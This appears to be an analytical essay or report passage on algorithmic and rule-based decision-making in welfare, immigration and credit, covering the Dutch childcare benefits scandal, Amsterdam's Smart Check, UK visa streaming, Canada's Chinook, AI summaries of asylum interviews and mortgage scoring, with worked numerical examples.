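The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and settles the account afterwards. Its share ranges from a third for high earners to 96% for low-income families. The tax office, which runs the scheme, falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. An algorithm was only part of the affair, although people often describe it as an algorithm scandal.

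Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the Dutch tax office's risk classification model, which scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. One of its inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch nationality received higher scores. According to the *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, the model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. If officials had checked foreign parents more often, those examples could have made foreign parents look riskier than they were.

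The office stopped payments to parents the model selected, and officials then investigated them by hand. These officials could not see which facts had produced a high score, so they could not tell whether a file had reached them because of nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax administration €2.75 million for handling dual-nationality data in a way it called "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper", as IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports. Pinsent Masons adds that the office should have deleted unlawfully held data in 2014 but still had nationality data on 1.4 million people four years later.

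People had written the rule that set the size of a parent's debt. Until 2021, the law said that when a revised allowance led to a recovery, the parent owed "the entire amount of the recovery". This could mean that the parent had to return the full overpayment, but the tax office took it to mean that a parent who could not prove part of the costs or hours had to return the whole year's allowance, even if she had acted in good faith.

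A low-income mother with a childcare bill of €12,500 might receive €12,000 and have to pay the other €500 herself, but find bank statements for only €400 of it. If the office accepted the €12,400 with proof of payment, her allowance would be 96% of that, or €11,904, and she would return €96. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she would have to return the full €12,000, 125 times as much. A high earner with the same bill and the same missing statement would have to return only about €4,200, because that is all they would have received. The rule was therefore harshest on the families least able to pay.

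Another rule made such a debt harder to repay. If an official had marked a parent as a fraudster and she owed more than €3,000, the office recorded deliberate intent or gross negligence by default, without checking, and parents with that label could not pay in instalments. In the example, the all-or-nothing rule raises the mother's debt from well below €3,000 to far above it. The Venice Commission reports that the office applied the label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. It found the label unjustified in 94% of cases, because officials had not recorded a proper reason, had no clear evidence or had not told the parents the grounds.

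### Who made the Dutch rule rigid?

Officials and judges kept the all-or-nothing rule in place for years. Some parents won in the lower courts, but the tax office appealed and the highest administrative court sided with it. That court reversed its position in October 2019, when it applied the principle of proportionality without waiting for Parliament to amend the law. Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration quoted in DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), says the law never obliged the tax office to demand everything back, so the courts did not have to approve such demands.

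This counts against the prediction of rigidity, which depends on officials being more flexible than software. In this case, trained officials and senior judges all had the power to read the law more sensibly, but they behaved much like a badly written program. Merton's reasons for such rigidity were also present. A large fraud by an organised group had come to light in 2013, and politicians and the public were pressing the office to be strict. Amnesty International adds that the office had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its new fraud detection methods.

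Officials also suspected innocent people without using a model. A special anti-fraud team, which staff could send tips to, investigated a childminding agency on the assumption that 80% of the parents it dealt with were "bad" and 20% "good". The office unlawfully stopped the allowance for whole groups of parents, and the investigation eventually found no fraud.

The model affected which parents were harmed, while the repayment rule largely determined how severely. If the office had removed citizenship from the model but kept the repayment rule, it would probably have selected fewer foreign parents, but anyone it did select could still have lost €12,000 over €100. If it had kept the model but demanded only what parents had been overpaid, it would still have discriminated against foreign parents through more investigations and suspended payments, but few would have lost their homes over a missing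 bank statement. Amnesty International describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal.

By mid-2021, about 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 each in compensation. This flat sum was easier to pay out than individual awards, but Amnesty International criticised it for offering no redress for the discrimination itself.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

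Amsterdam's welfare department knew about the childcare scandal when it developed Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications needed investigation. It also had a warning from Rotterdam, where an algorithm had ranked welfare recipients partly on their clothing and their fluency in Dutch. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, reports that Smart Check used 15 data points. The data it lists include information about housing, income, assets and earlier benefits, but not nationality. An employee checked every application the model selected, a second investigated it if necessary, and a third made the decision.

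*The Limits of Ethical AI*, an investigation by Lighthouse Reports with the newspaper Trouw and MIT Technology Review, follows the project over several years. The city spent hundreds of thousands of euros, chose a model that people could interpret, hired consultants and sought the views of a council of welfare recipients. The council sharply criticised the idea. Early tests found ethnic bias, so the developers reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others.

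A standard way to do this gives each past case a weight

*w* = *P*(group) × *P*(label) / *P*(group and label)

where the label is whether officials marked the case for investigation. The weight is above 1 for combinations that are rarer than they would be if group and label were unrelated, and below 1 for those that are more common. The table applies it to 1,000 invented applications.

| | Born abroad | Born in the Netherlands |
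|---|---|---|
| Past applications | 300 | 700 |
| Marked for investigation | 120 (40%) | 140 (20%) |
| Weight of each marked case | 0.65 | 1.30 |
| Weight of each unmarked case | 1.23 | 0.93 |
| Share marked after weighting | 26% | 26% |

In the weighted data, being born abroad, or a proxy for it taken alone, no longer signals that an application needs investigating. But each marked case from a Dutch-born applicant now counts twice as much as one from an applicant born abroad, so facts that were common among those Dutch-born applicants become stronger signals. If more women than men share those facts, the model will flag more women, even though no weight depends on sex. The weights also balance only the past cases, and new applicants may differ from them.

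Something like this seems to have happened in the pilot, which ran on real applications from April to July 2023. The model was still biased, but against different groups. According to MIT Technology Review, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. Lighthouse Reports found that it was no more effective than the caseworkers it was meant to replace. The city then abandoned the project. The city's register lists September 2023 as the end date, while Lighthouse Reports says officials shelved it for good in autumn 2024.

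Smart Check is unusual because the city compared the model with its own staff. Before the results were in, the city wrote in its register entry that the model treated groups more equally than current practice did on almost every sensitive characteristic, and that it judged applications better than an employee. By the city's analysis, then, caseworkers' decisions had disparities too. The pilot contradicted the claim of better judgement but did not show that caseworkers were fair. With no gain in accuracy, there was little reason to accept a new set of biases.

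The model and its data were at fault in this case, though the model's task came from a policy of looking for fraud among welfare applicants. Probably few people suffered much harm, because the pilot lasted only a few months and staff checked the model's choices. The developers designed the model with the precautions that experts recommend, but they learned that it did not work only by testing it on real applicants.

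Lighthouse Reports could check the results because the city agreed to run the journalists' code on data that privacy law barred it from sharing. Outside auditors could check other welfare models the same way, without seeing anyone's file.

### Britain's Universal Credit model

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions found bias in one of its machine-learning models and kept using it. New claimants of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, can request an advance while they wait for their first payment, and the model selects some of these requests for fraud checks. In December 2024 the *Guardian* reported on an internal fairness analysis that the department had released under freedom of information law. The analysis found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" in whom the model selected, related to age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department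 had not tested for bias by race, sex or religion.

The department argued that using the model remained reasonable and proportionate, partly because a person made the final decision. Human review protects claimants only to the extent that officials clear those the model wrongly selects, and Allegheny's screeners did little to correct scores that were too high. Even claimants whom officials clear may wait longer for money they need immediately.

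A statistically significant disparity can be small. Suppose the model wrongly selects 2.0% of one group and 2.2% of another, with 100,000 people in each. Chance would very rarely produce such a difference, but it means one extra person in every 500 is wrongly selected. Publishing the rates for each group would show whether the real gap is closer to this or to the twofold difference in the Amsterdam example. The public would also need the same rates for requests that staff choose without the model, since a biased model might still be an improvement on the staff's choices.

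### Matching records to pay people

Public inquiries and journalists study systems that have gone badly wrong, so these cases are weak evidence of how often welfare software fails. Some automated systems work well enough to attract little notice. In the United States, for example, schools and state agencies compare lists of pupils with food-assistance records and give free school meals to children who appear in both, without an application. This is called direct certification.

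This is data matching, as Robodebt was, but the office does not have to infer anything, because living in a household that receives food assistance makes a child eligible for free meals. By contrast, an annual income does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, and a deposit is not necessarily income.

Even at the same error rate, mistakes have different consequences in the two systems. If the school program misses eligible children, their families can still fill in the ordinary form. If a debt program sends people false demands, they have to find old payslips, and anyone who has moved house and never sees the letter will end up with a debt they don't owe. An office can therefore accept a much higher error rate in software that offers people something than in software that takes something away.

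Automation can also help an office look for overpayments if officials check the results. Australia's department did this before Robodebt, and the royal commission thought its officers' reviews had probably already recovered most of the overpaid money. The commission accepted that automation could improve government services "when done well".

Automatic enrolment reaches only people whom another office has already recorded. If that office wrongly refuses a family food assistance, automatic enrolment will miss the children too. Their parents may never apply for the meals, because their neighbours got them without applying.

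## What does immigration screening show?

Britain and Canada both use software to help staff handle visa applications. A wrong refusal can be harder to put right than a missed enrolment for school meals, where the family can still fill in the ordinary form. A man whom Britain refuses a visa for his mother's funeral can apply again, but the funeral may be over by then. The predictions are hard to test in this field because many applicants have no right of appeal, offices seldom learn whether a refusal was right, and a government may want its staff to be strict. Decisions by staff are also uneven enough that software could improve on them and still be bad.

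### Judges who disagree

To win asylum in the United States, an applicant has to convince an immigration judge that they would face persecution at home. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) concluded in *Refugee Roulette* that the result depends largely on which official decides the claim. They wrote that the most important moment in many cases is when a clerk randomly assigns the case.

Reason's *Oh, to Be Chinese in Orlando* reports the study's finding that between January 2000 and August 2004, 54% of applicants won asylum in San Francisco and 12% in Atlanta, against a national average of 40%. Part of the gap comes from who applied where, since Chinese applicants, for example, had better chances than Haitians. If the two courts had heard identical cases, these rates would mean that at least 42 of every 100 applicants would have won in San Francisco and lost in Atlanta.

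*Refugee Roulette* also found that the chance of winning asylum depended strongly on the judge's gender and earlier career, and on whether the applicant had a lawyer. Pickens (2019) charts the study's data in *Asylum grant rates by judge's gender and previous work experience*. Female judges granted asylum in 54% of cases and male judges in 37%. The rate was about 34% for one group of male judges who had worked in government and 64% for female judges who had worked for a non-governmental organisation. These averages don't separate the effect of judges' leanings from that of the mix of cases in their cities. Comparisons between judges in the same court are better evidence because those judges are assigned cases at random.

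In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017) used machine learning to predict how asylum cases would end. Predictable decisions are part of Weber's formal rationality, but accurate forecasts made before the judge has heard the evidence suggest that the evidence affects decisions less than it should.

The problem seems to have grown. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, an analysis of later court records by a research centre at Syracuse University, considered whether pressure to decide faster was responsible. It found no definite link, but noted that other administrative courts had become less consistent when managers pushed them to clear a backlog. In Britain, *An inspection of asylum casework*, by the immigration inspectorate (ICIBI), cites a concern from an earlier inspection that the Home Office, the interior ministry,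 might have harmed the quality of asylum decisions in clearing its backlog.

Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommended better training and stronger, more independent appeals rather than forcing judges to meet quotas. The law professor Stephen Legomsky replied that people sometimes have to live with inconsistency, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*. A program could make decisions consistent, but one that copied Atlanta's judges would refuse 88% of applicants everywhere.

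### Red, amber and green

In 2015 the Home Office began using a "streaming tool" to sort visa applications by risk. David Bolt, then the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, described it in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017) as a decision tree of yes-or-no questions that rated each application green, amber or red. By his next inspection, reported in *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020), the tool was a small database that added up scores for factors such as nationality, age, occupation, travel history and recent immigration offences by similar people.

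In Bolt's description, staff changed the streaming tool's scores as new figures and feedback came in, so the tool was a rule-based system that used statistics about past cases. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) groups it with reinforcement learning, but that does not fit Bolt's description, because a reinforcement learning program adjusts itself according to its results.

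The colour determined how long an officer was supposed to spend on an application. At Croydon, the target for visit visas was 75 green, 35 amber or 25 red decisions a day. The table shows what happened there in January and February 2017. The last column assumes a working day of seven and a half hours.

| Rating | Applications | Granted | Refused | Target time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 96% | 4% | 6 minutes |
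| Amber | 3,662 | 81% | 19% | 13 minutes |
| Red | 6,421 | 49% | 51% | 18 minutes |

Officers sometimes decided cases faster than their targets required. In Istanbul, the average reached 137 decisions per officer per day in November 2016, or just over three minutes per decision.

The gap between green and red is weak evidence that the ratings influenced officers, although Foxglove, a legal non-profit that later challenged the tool, argued that it showed this. A tool that accurately picked out weak applications would produce the same gap even if officers never saw the colours. To measure the ratings' influence, the Home Office would have had to give officers the same applications with different colours.

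Officers often went against the rating, granting red applications or refusing green ones more than 3,600 times in those two months, about 15% of all decisions. Doing so took extra work, because the office's checks required a manager to review these decisions. Croydon had five managers, so each would have had about 18 to review every working day. Managers had to check decisions that matched the rating only as part of general quality control. When inspectors disputed decisions in the files they sampled, managers appeared to use the rating to justify those decisions.

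In his later inspection, Bolt was satisfied that officers did not refuse red applications automatically. He was less sure that they considered each green one on its merits, because they granted nearly all of them. If officers' oversight was superficial, it was therefore easier to see where the tool favoured the applicant. This still put other applicants at a disadvantage. An applicant with a red rating had to satisfy an officer who was looking for problems, while an equally weak application with a green rating might have been granted in six minutes.

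### How one refusal could lead to the next

British law bans discrimination by nationality but lets ministers authorise closer examination of people from listed countries. According to UK Human Rights Blog, the streaming tool automatically gave a red rating to applicants from countries on a "suspect" list. A country could get onto the list by accumulating "adverse events", which included refused visas as well as overstaying and illegal work. A red rating could therefore lead to more refusals, which could keep the country on the list. Bolt also found "Previous Refusals" among the standard building blocks in the guidance on streaming.

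Whether a country gets stuck on the list depends on the threshold for listing it. An older authorisation, the Home Office's *Equality (Transit Visa, Entry Clearance …) Authorisation 2011*, let a minister list a nationality if its total of refusals, other adverse decisions and breaches of immigration law in any one of the previous three months exceeded both 150 and 50 for every 1,000 people admitted.

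In an invented example, a country has 10,000 visa applicants a month, and everyone who gets a visa counts as admitted. Officers doing ordinary checks refuse 4% of applicants, so there are 400 refusals and 9,600 admissions, or 42 refusals per 1,000 admissions, which is under the limit. Then a forger sells false bank statements for a month, refusals jump, and the minister lists the country. Officers now examine every applicant from the country more closely and refuse 8%, so there are 800 refusals and 9,200 admissions, or 87 per 1,000. The police catch the forger and applicants are as honest as they were before, but the closer examination alone keeps the country above the limit, while a country with identical applicants and no bad month stays off the list.

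The Home Office (2015) replaced that authorisation in February 2015, so the streaming tool may have worked with other thresholds. The example also assumes that closer examination raises refusals among the same applicants. Some of the extra refusals might be correct, because officers who look harder find more false documents. The comparison between countries would still be unfair, because officers did not check applicants from the unlisted country as closely. This is the same problem of uneven checking, in this case authorised by a minister.

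Bolt reports that the tool also used records of people who had broken their visa conditions after arriving. These are better data, because an overstay does not depend on an officer's opinion of an application. But the Home Office can observe overstays only among people it admits. If it refuses the man who wants to attend his mother's funeral, it will never find out whether he would have gone home afterwards. Even if the refusal was a mistake, it will look like a correct decision in the records. The Home Office could estimate how often this happens by admitting a random sample of borderline applicants and counting how many leave on time, but few ministers would want to defend such an experiment.

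### Nationality went away and came back

In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, represented by Foxglove, sought judicial review of the tool. The Home Office suspended the tool that August, before a court ruled. Civil Service World's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* quotes the government's lawyers, who wrote that the redesign did not mean the home secretary accepted the allegations.

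Neal (2023), in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, describes what came next. At first, staff checked four conditions by hand: the applicant had recently travelled to Britain or Ireland or lived elsewhere in Europe, the applicant or a sponsor had been in work for two years, the stay would last under a month, and the trip would cost no more than a tenth of the applicant's annual income. An application that met at least three went to a junior officer as "non-complex". Nationality was no longer a criterion, but some of the conditions could act as proxies for it. A £2,000 trip, for example, meets the cost condition only if the applicant earns at least £20,000 a year, which is ordinary in some countries but rare in others.

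In October 2021 the Home Office reintroduced a list of nationalities for closer examination, and a month later it partly automated the sorting of applications again. David Neal, Bolt's successor, found that the new system appeared to comply with equality law and that officers were generally deciding applications on their merits, though the applications marked complex took longer. Managers said that in the long term they planned to use the Immigration Rules to permit closer scrutiny of some nationalities.

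Most of the unequal treatment therefore came from policy. Ministers authorised extra checks by nationality both before the streaming tool existed and after it had gone. Careful officials working from the same list without the software would also have examined those people more closely. The software applied the list to every applicant with little effort, and attached a colour to each file that the officer saw before deciding. A court might have objected to the colour, because the law allowed ministers to order closer checks but not to prejudge the decision.

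The business plan of the Home Office's visa directorate is poor evidence that anyone designed the streaming tool to keep visitors out. The directorate did promise in the plan to help reduce net migration to the tens of thousands, but short visits don't count towards net migration. In the same plan, it valued the tool for cutting costs and supporting security.

Some of the tool's faults benefited nobody. Croydon staff recalled that when somebody temporarily deleted one question, applications that should have been rated green were rated amber, which made extra work. An internal review in September 2018 found that officers had granted 65% of Indian applications rated red, and concluded that the criteria "could be tighter". Among people applying to settle in Britain in early 2017, Croydon granted 72% of red applications but only 63% of amber ones. The extra checks on red cases may have turned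 up evidence in the applicants' favour. If they didn't, the tool ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

### Refusals that nobody reviews

Before the streaming tool, British officials were already refusing many people they should have admitted. ILPA's *Committee Briefing re Clause 24* (2012), from an association of immigration lawyers, reports that the success rate of appeals over family visit visas rose from 19% in 2004 to 45% in 2010. As with Australia's aged care reviews, this is not the error rate for all refusals, but no algorithm had rated these applications. The government proposed removing the full right of appeal, partly because people were using it far more than expected.

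Some other applicants can ask for an administrative review, in which the Home Office checks its own decision for errors. Official guidance from 2019 excluded visitors from these reviews too. Bolt's figures show that reviewers overturned about 27% of the decisions they handled for overseas applicants in both 2016–17 and 2017–18. EIN, an immigration law information service, reports that inspectors in 2025 found the system "failing badly". Reviews under the EU Settlement Scheme, for European citizens already living in Britain, took an average of 836 days, against an original standard of 28.

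Tribunals caught Robodebt's averaging error early, but the department ignored them. A visa office whose decisions seldom reach a tribunal gets few such warnings, so a short list of known errors doesn't show that its software works. The office also can't use successful appeals to tell whether the software makes more mistakes than its staff did.

### Ready-made reasons in Canada

Canada's immigration department (IRCC) has used a tool called Chinook since 2018 for study permits, work permits and visitor visas. IRCC's public account, *Processing aids*, describes it as an Excel-based display that contains no artificial intelligence. The tool gathers information from the slow-loading main case system onto one screen. A later IRCC briefing, *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024), adds that it is meant to shorten processing times. According to The Logic's *Internal IRCC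 tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns*, court documents showed that officers could also use Chinook to flag applications as risky and to get standard wording for refusals. The public learned of the tool through that litigation.

The Federal Court (2024) examined such a refusal in the case of Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a background in chemical engineering. The pandemic had halted her production business, and she had a place on a Canadian master's course in management. Her application explained what she hoped to learn and how it would help her run a new workshop. The officer refused it partly because the course did not seem a logical next step, and partly because taking her son with her weakened her ties to Iran, although her husband was staying there.

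The court set the refusal aside because the officer had not explained why they doubted such a detailed plan, or why leaving a husband in Iran gave Mehrara too little reason to return. Mehrara's lawyers had argued that officers who see a summary may not read the rest of the file, but the court did not blame Chinook. The judge found it speculative to claim that Chinook had limited the officer's discretion, and kept the usual presumption that an official has considered all the evidence.

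Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, find that the Federal Court took the same approach in four other cases. Using software does not make a refusal unlawful, and the applicant has to show how it led to a particular error. One applicant lost because he had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to miss anything. In two other cases, the court overturned refusals because the reasons were illogical or did not engage with the applicant's study plan. The court accepted that officers may use stock phrases if they have thought about the case.

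That is a sensible rule for judging one decision, but it is hard on applicants because the department does not keep some of what Chinook generates. Mehrara could not show what had been on the officer's screen. The judge thought the application and the written reasons were enough to decide her case. Karas and Asadi report that he also cautioned that systematic deletion may not be best practice where the tool displays risk indicators.

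Stock refusals did not originate with Chinook. Bolt found generic notes at Croydon that did not reflect the applicant's circumstances, and refusal notices with factual mistakes and unclear reasons. Officers with dozens of files a day will reuse wording whether or not a spreadsheet supplies it. Stock wording does help applicants in one way, because a judge can see when it doesn't fit the case. If a language model wrote a refusal that mentioned Mehrara's workshop, her degree and her husband, the court would find it harder to tell whether anyone had weighed them.

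### Summaries of asylum interviews

Britain has begun using language models at an earlier stage, to prepare material for the officials who decide asylum claims. One tool summarises the transcript of the applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other finds and summarises official guidance on conditions in the applicant's country. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on pilots that ran between May and December 2024.

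Officials with interview summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes, or 32%, faster than a comparison group. The search tool saved 37 minutes per case. These savings are only rough estimates, because the officials recorded the times themselves and the Home Office chose the participating offices based on availability. In quality checks on a sample of decisions, results were similar with and without each tool.

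But technical specialists had read every interview summary before officials could use it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead as usual. The quality checks therefore show only how officials decide with approved summaries, not how they would decide with the other 9%. Without this review, if the tool summarised 1,000 interviews at that rate, about 90 people would have a faulty account of what they said on file.

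These are the clearest machine failures in British or Canadian screening, because no minister or manager wanted a summary to leave out part of a claim. But officials misread long transcripts too, and the evaluation gives no comparable figure for officials' own notes. A newer model might do better. According to *Automating the hostile environment*, by the campaign group Open Rights Group, the Home Office planned to use ChatGPT-4, which is far behind the models of late 2026.

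Officials could check the summaries for errors against the transcript, but the summaries did not say where in it to find each point. Some officials said this left them with little time saved. An official who reads all 50 pages will probably notice if the summary leaves out a threat, but the summary then saves less time. Nobody interviewed felt that the summaries had influenced a decision, but interviews are weak evidence about automation bias.

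The pilot was also too small to rule out an effect on who gets asylum. The interview-summary groups logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. If about half the applicants in each group succeeded, even a difference of 11 percentage points in the success rate would not have been statistically significant. The evaluation found no significant difference for the most common nationality, but that comparison used even fewer cases. It also reports that there were too few cases to test every characteristic.

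Open Rights Group reports that the search tool is now available to all asylum decision-makers. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament in March, the responsible minister, Norris (2026), still described both tools as pilots and repeated the time savings without mentioning the 9%. A month later Norris told Parliament that officials could use the summary tool only to help them work on a claim, not to decide it. That stops the software from deciding a claim alone, but an official can still rely on a summary that omits the reason a person fled.

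EIN reports a legal opinion that the tools may breach duties of fairness, data protection and equality. A court would still have to accept that argument in a future case. Before then, the Home Office could test the risk directly, using old interviews whose summaries have known faults.

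## What does credit scoring show?

Lenders have used statistical scores since the 1950s, so credit offers the longest record of what happens when a formula replaces an official's judgement. It should also be the best case for formal rationality, because a lender's goal, getting its money back with interest, is narrow and measurable. A lender learns whether the people it accepted repaid, but it seldom finds out whether those it refused would have, just as a visa office seldom finds out whether the people it refused would have gone home on time.

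### From character to points

Bank loan officers used to meet applicants. *Classification situations* (Fourcade and Healy, 2013) describes how these officers judged people partly by appearance, manner and conversation, listened to local gossip, and relied on their own ideas about the morals of different kinds of customer. Merchants had trouble deciding whom to trust, and in the 1870s and 1880s they began to share lists of customers who hadn't paid (Kiviat, 2019). The first statistical ratings still drew on marriages, promotions and arrests. In the 1970s, US government institutions endorsed scoring as a neutral method that would end racial discrimination in lending, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination by race, religion and marital status, among other grounds.

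A scorecard is a table that assigns points to facts in a person's credit file. The lender adds up the points and compares the total with a cut-off. This invented scorecard uses four facts.

| Fact in the file | Points available | One applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments in the past two years | None 220, one 190, more 150 | 220 |
| Length of credit history | Over ten years 180, two to ten 160, under two 130 | 160 |
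| Share of credit card limit in use | Under 30% 120, 30–80% 105, over 80% 90 | 90 |
| Loan applications in the past six months | None 90, one or more 70 | 90 |
| Total | | 560 |

Modellers often fit the points by logistic regression, the method behind the risk score for benefit claims, and then rescale them so that a fixed number of points doubles the odds of repayment. Suppose that 20 borrowers repay for every one who defaults at a score of 600, and that 20 more points double those odds:

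odds = 20 × 2^((score − 600)/20)

If the lender earns €500 when a borrower repays and loses €5,000 when one defaults, it breaks even when the odds of repayment are 10 to 1. A score of 580 points corresponds to those odds, so the lender puts the cut-off there. It refuses this applicant because she has 560 points, which means odds of only 5 to 1. She has never paid a bill late, but last month she put a new boiler on her credit card. Before that, she was using under 30% of her limit and had 590 points, which would have got her the loan. A loan officer might have asked about the boiler, but might also have turned her down because of her accent.

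### Underwriters and a program judge the same loans

Freddie Mac, a company that buys home loans from American lenders, released an automated system called Loan Prospector in 1995. Until then, human underwriters assessed most mortgage applications, applying written guidelines with some discretion. *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003) reports an earlier study that compared human underwriters with Loan Prospector on nearly 1,000 loans. A lender had made the loans in 1993 and 1994 and sold them to Freddie Mac as part of an affordable housing initiative. Underwriters had rated each loan "accept" or "caution". The researchers ran the same files through two versions of the program and checked which borrowers later fell 90 days behind on payments. The arrears figures below combine the study's results for smaller groups of loans, with the average for all the loans set at 1.

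| | Underwriters | 1995 program | 2000 program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of loans rated "accept" | 51.5% | 44.8% | 87.4% |
| Arrears among "accept" loans | 1.03 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Arrears among "caution" loans | 0.96 | 1.63 | 3.08 |

The loans that underwriters had marked "caution" did no worse than the ones they had accepted. Both versions of the program separated good loans from bad much better than the underwriters did, and the later version also accepted far more people. However, Gates and colleagues worked for the company that owned the program, and their sample included only loans that the lender had made. The underwriters may have been better at spotting the hopeless applications, which the sample left out. Still, this is about as clear a win over a human baseline as any in the record of automated decisions.

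Later versions of the program also accepted more low- and moderate-income households. When Gates and colleagues applied successive versions to the same applications from 2002, the acceptance rate for these households rose from about 52% with the 1995 version to 83% with the 2002 version. The rise does not all reflect better prediction, because the acceptance rate also depends on where the lender sets the cut-off.

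Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025), in *Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics*, separate the effect of automation from the effect of the rules being automated. Fannie Mae at first automated its existing manual rules, while its competitor Freddie Mac introduced new statistical ones. Early users of Freddie Mac's system increased their lending at high loan-to-income ratios by 17%, across the range of borrower incomes. This wider access came from the new rules. Automation itself cut the time from application to closing by only about two days.

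The extra credit also pushed up house prices, which offset part of borrowers' gains. Because lenders on the same system changed their standards at the same time, lending and house prices in different places moved more closely together. Loan officers using their own judgment would have been very unlikely to all change their standards at once. In 2023, about two-thirds of new US mortgages still went through one of these two companies' systems.

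### Did discrimination fall?

Munnell and colleagues found that in the early 1990s lenders refused Black and Hispanic mortgage applicants about 8 percentage points more often than white applicants with similar finances. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) repeated the comparison with confidential records from 2018 and 2019. They found smaller unexplained gaps of 2 points for Black applicants and about 1 point for Hispanic and Asian applicants.

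Software probably explains only part of the fall. Bhutta and colleagues attribute it to better compliance with fair lending law. They found no clear sign that unexplained gaps were smaller at online lenders, whose staff never meet the borrower, than at other lenders. Staff can also depart from the automated recommendation, which could reintroduce bias. But the lenders that were least strict with white applicants had almost no unexplained gap, which suggests that part of the remaining gap comes from risks missing from the data, such as low cash reserves.

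The total gap is much larger. Lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants, mostly because of lower credit scores and heavier debts. A race-blind formula carries these differences into its decisions, and Bhutta and colleagues point out that discrimination elsewhere, such as in the job market, may have produced some of them.

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) reported in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* that algorithmic lenders discriminated less on price than lenders with face-to-face contact, and did not discriminate in approvals. Across lenders, Black and Hispanic borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more for loans to buy a home, or about $158 a year on $200,000. In their 2022 version, however, online lenders had price gaps similar to those of other lenders on loans backed by Fannie Mae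 and Freddie Mac, and smaller ones only on some government-insured loans. Bhutta and colleagues add that the estimates of discrimination in approvals did not account for credit scores. The evidence that removing the face-to-face meeting removes bias in mortgage lending is therefore weaker than it first appeared.

It holds up better for small business loans during the pandemic. Under the Paycheck Protection Program, lenders chose which firms to serve but lost nothing if a firm failed to repay, so differences in risk could not justify unequal treatment. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, found that Black-owned firms got these loans mainly from automated online lenders, especially in areas with more racial hostility. Traditional banks lent more to Black-owned firms after automating their procedures. Some of the improvement came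 from removing human bias, and some came because automation made small loans worthwhile and let banks reach more places.

### When the file is thin

A single cut-off can treat two groups unequally if the score is more accurate for one than for the other. Suppose a lender applies the same cut-off to two groups of 100 applicants, and 80 people in each group would repay. If 90% of the good borrowers in the first group score above the cut-off, but only 70% of those in the second, the lender wrongly refuses 8 people in the first group and 24 in the second. If it also refuses all 20 people in each group who would default, 29% of the people it refuses in the first group would have repaid (8 of 28), compared with 55% in the second (24 of 44).

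Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found a difference of this kind in the US mortgage market, using records on 50 million people. They used a common measure of accuracy, the chance that a randomly chosen borrower who defaults has a worse score than a randomly chosen one who repays. A widely used credit score was 7% to 9% less accurate by this measure for minority or low-income applicants. To include people mortgage lenders had refused, they looked at whether those people kept up payments on other debts, such as car loans.

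Blattner and Nelson then tried to repair the score by fitting a separate model for each group and by giving some groups more influence on the fit. Neither helped much, even with machine-learning models that used hundreds of facts from each file. Features of the files themselves, such as few loans, short histories and past defaults, explained roughly half of the gap in accuracy. They estimate that equally precise scores would cut the disparity in approval rates by about half.

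A refusal also helps keep a file thin, because someone who can't get a loan can't build a record of repaying one. Such a file can do harm even if every line is accurate. These wrongful refusals are sorting errors that fuller records would reduce, but a lender can't remove them by buying a better algorithm. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan note that later research has looked at extra sources of data that might help people with thin files.

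Better algorithms help some borrowers more than others. Fuster and colleagues compared machine learning with older models on US mortgage data and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from the switch. Blattner and Nelson cite an early version of that study to warn that machine learning could lower approval rates for disadvantaged groups, whereas Bhutta and colleagues take the 2022 version to show that it could slightly narrow the gap in refusals. Loan prices may not become more equal even if approval rates do.

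Suppose an old model gives 200 borrowers, 100 from each of two groups, a 10% risk of default, and a better model puts half of them at 5% and the other half at 15%. If 60 of the safer borrowers come from the first group and 40 from the second, most of the first group will pay less and most of the second group will pay more. The gap between what the two groups pay will have grown, although the prediction for every borrower is more accurate.

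### Access on unequal terms

Lenders can use a score to set the price of a loan instead of refusing it. In the scorecard example, the woman with the boiler has repayment odds of 5 to 1. The lender would break even on borrowers with those odds if it earned €1,000 from each one who repaid, twice what it needs at the cut-off, so it could lend to her at a higher price.

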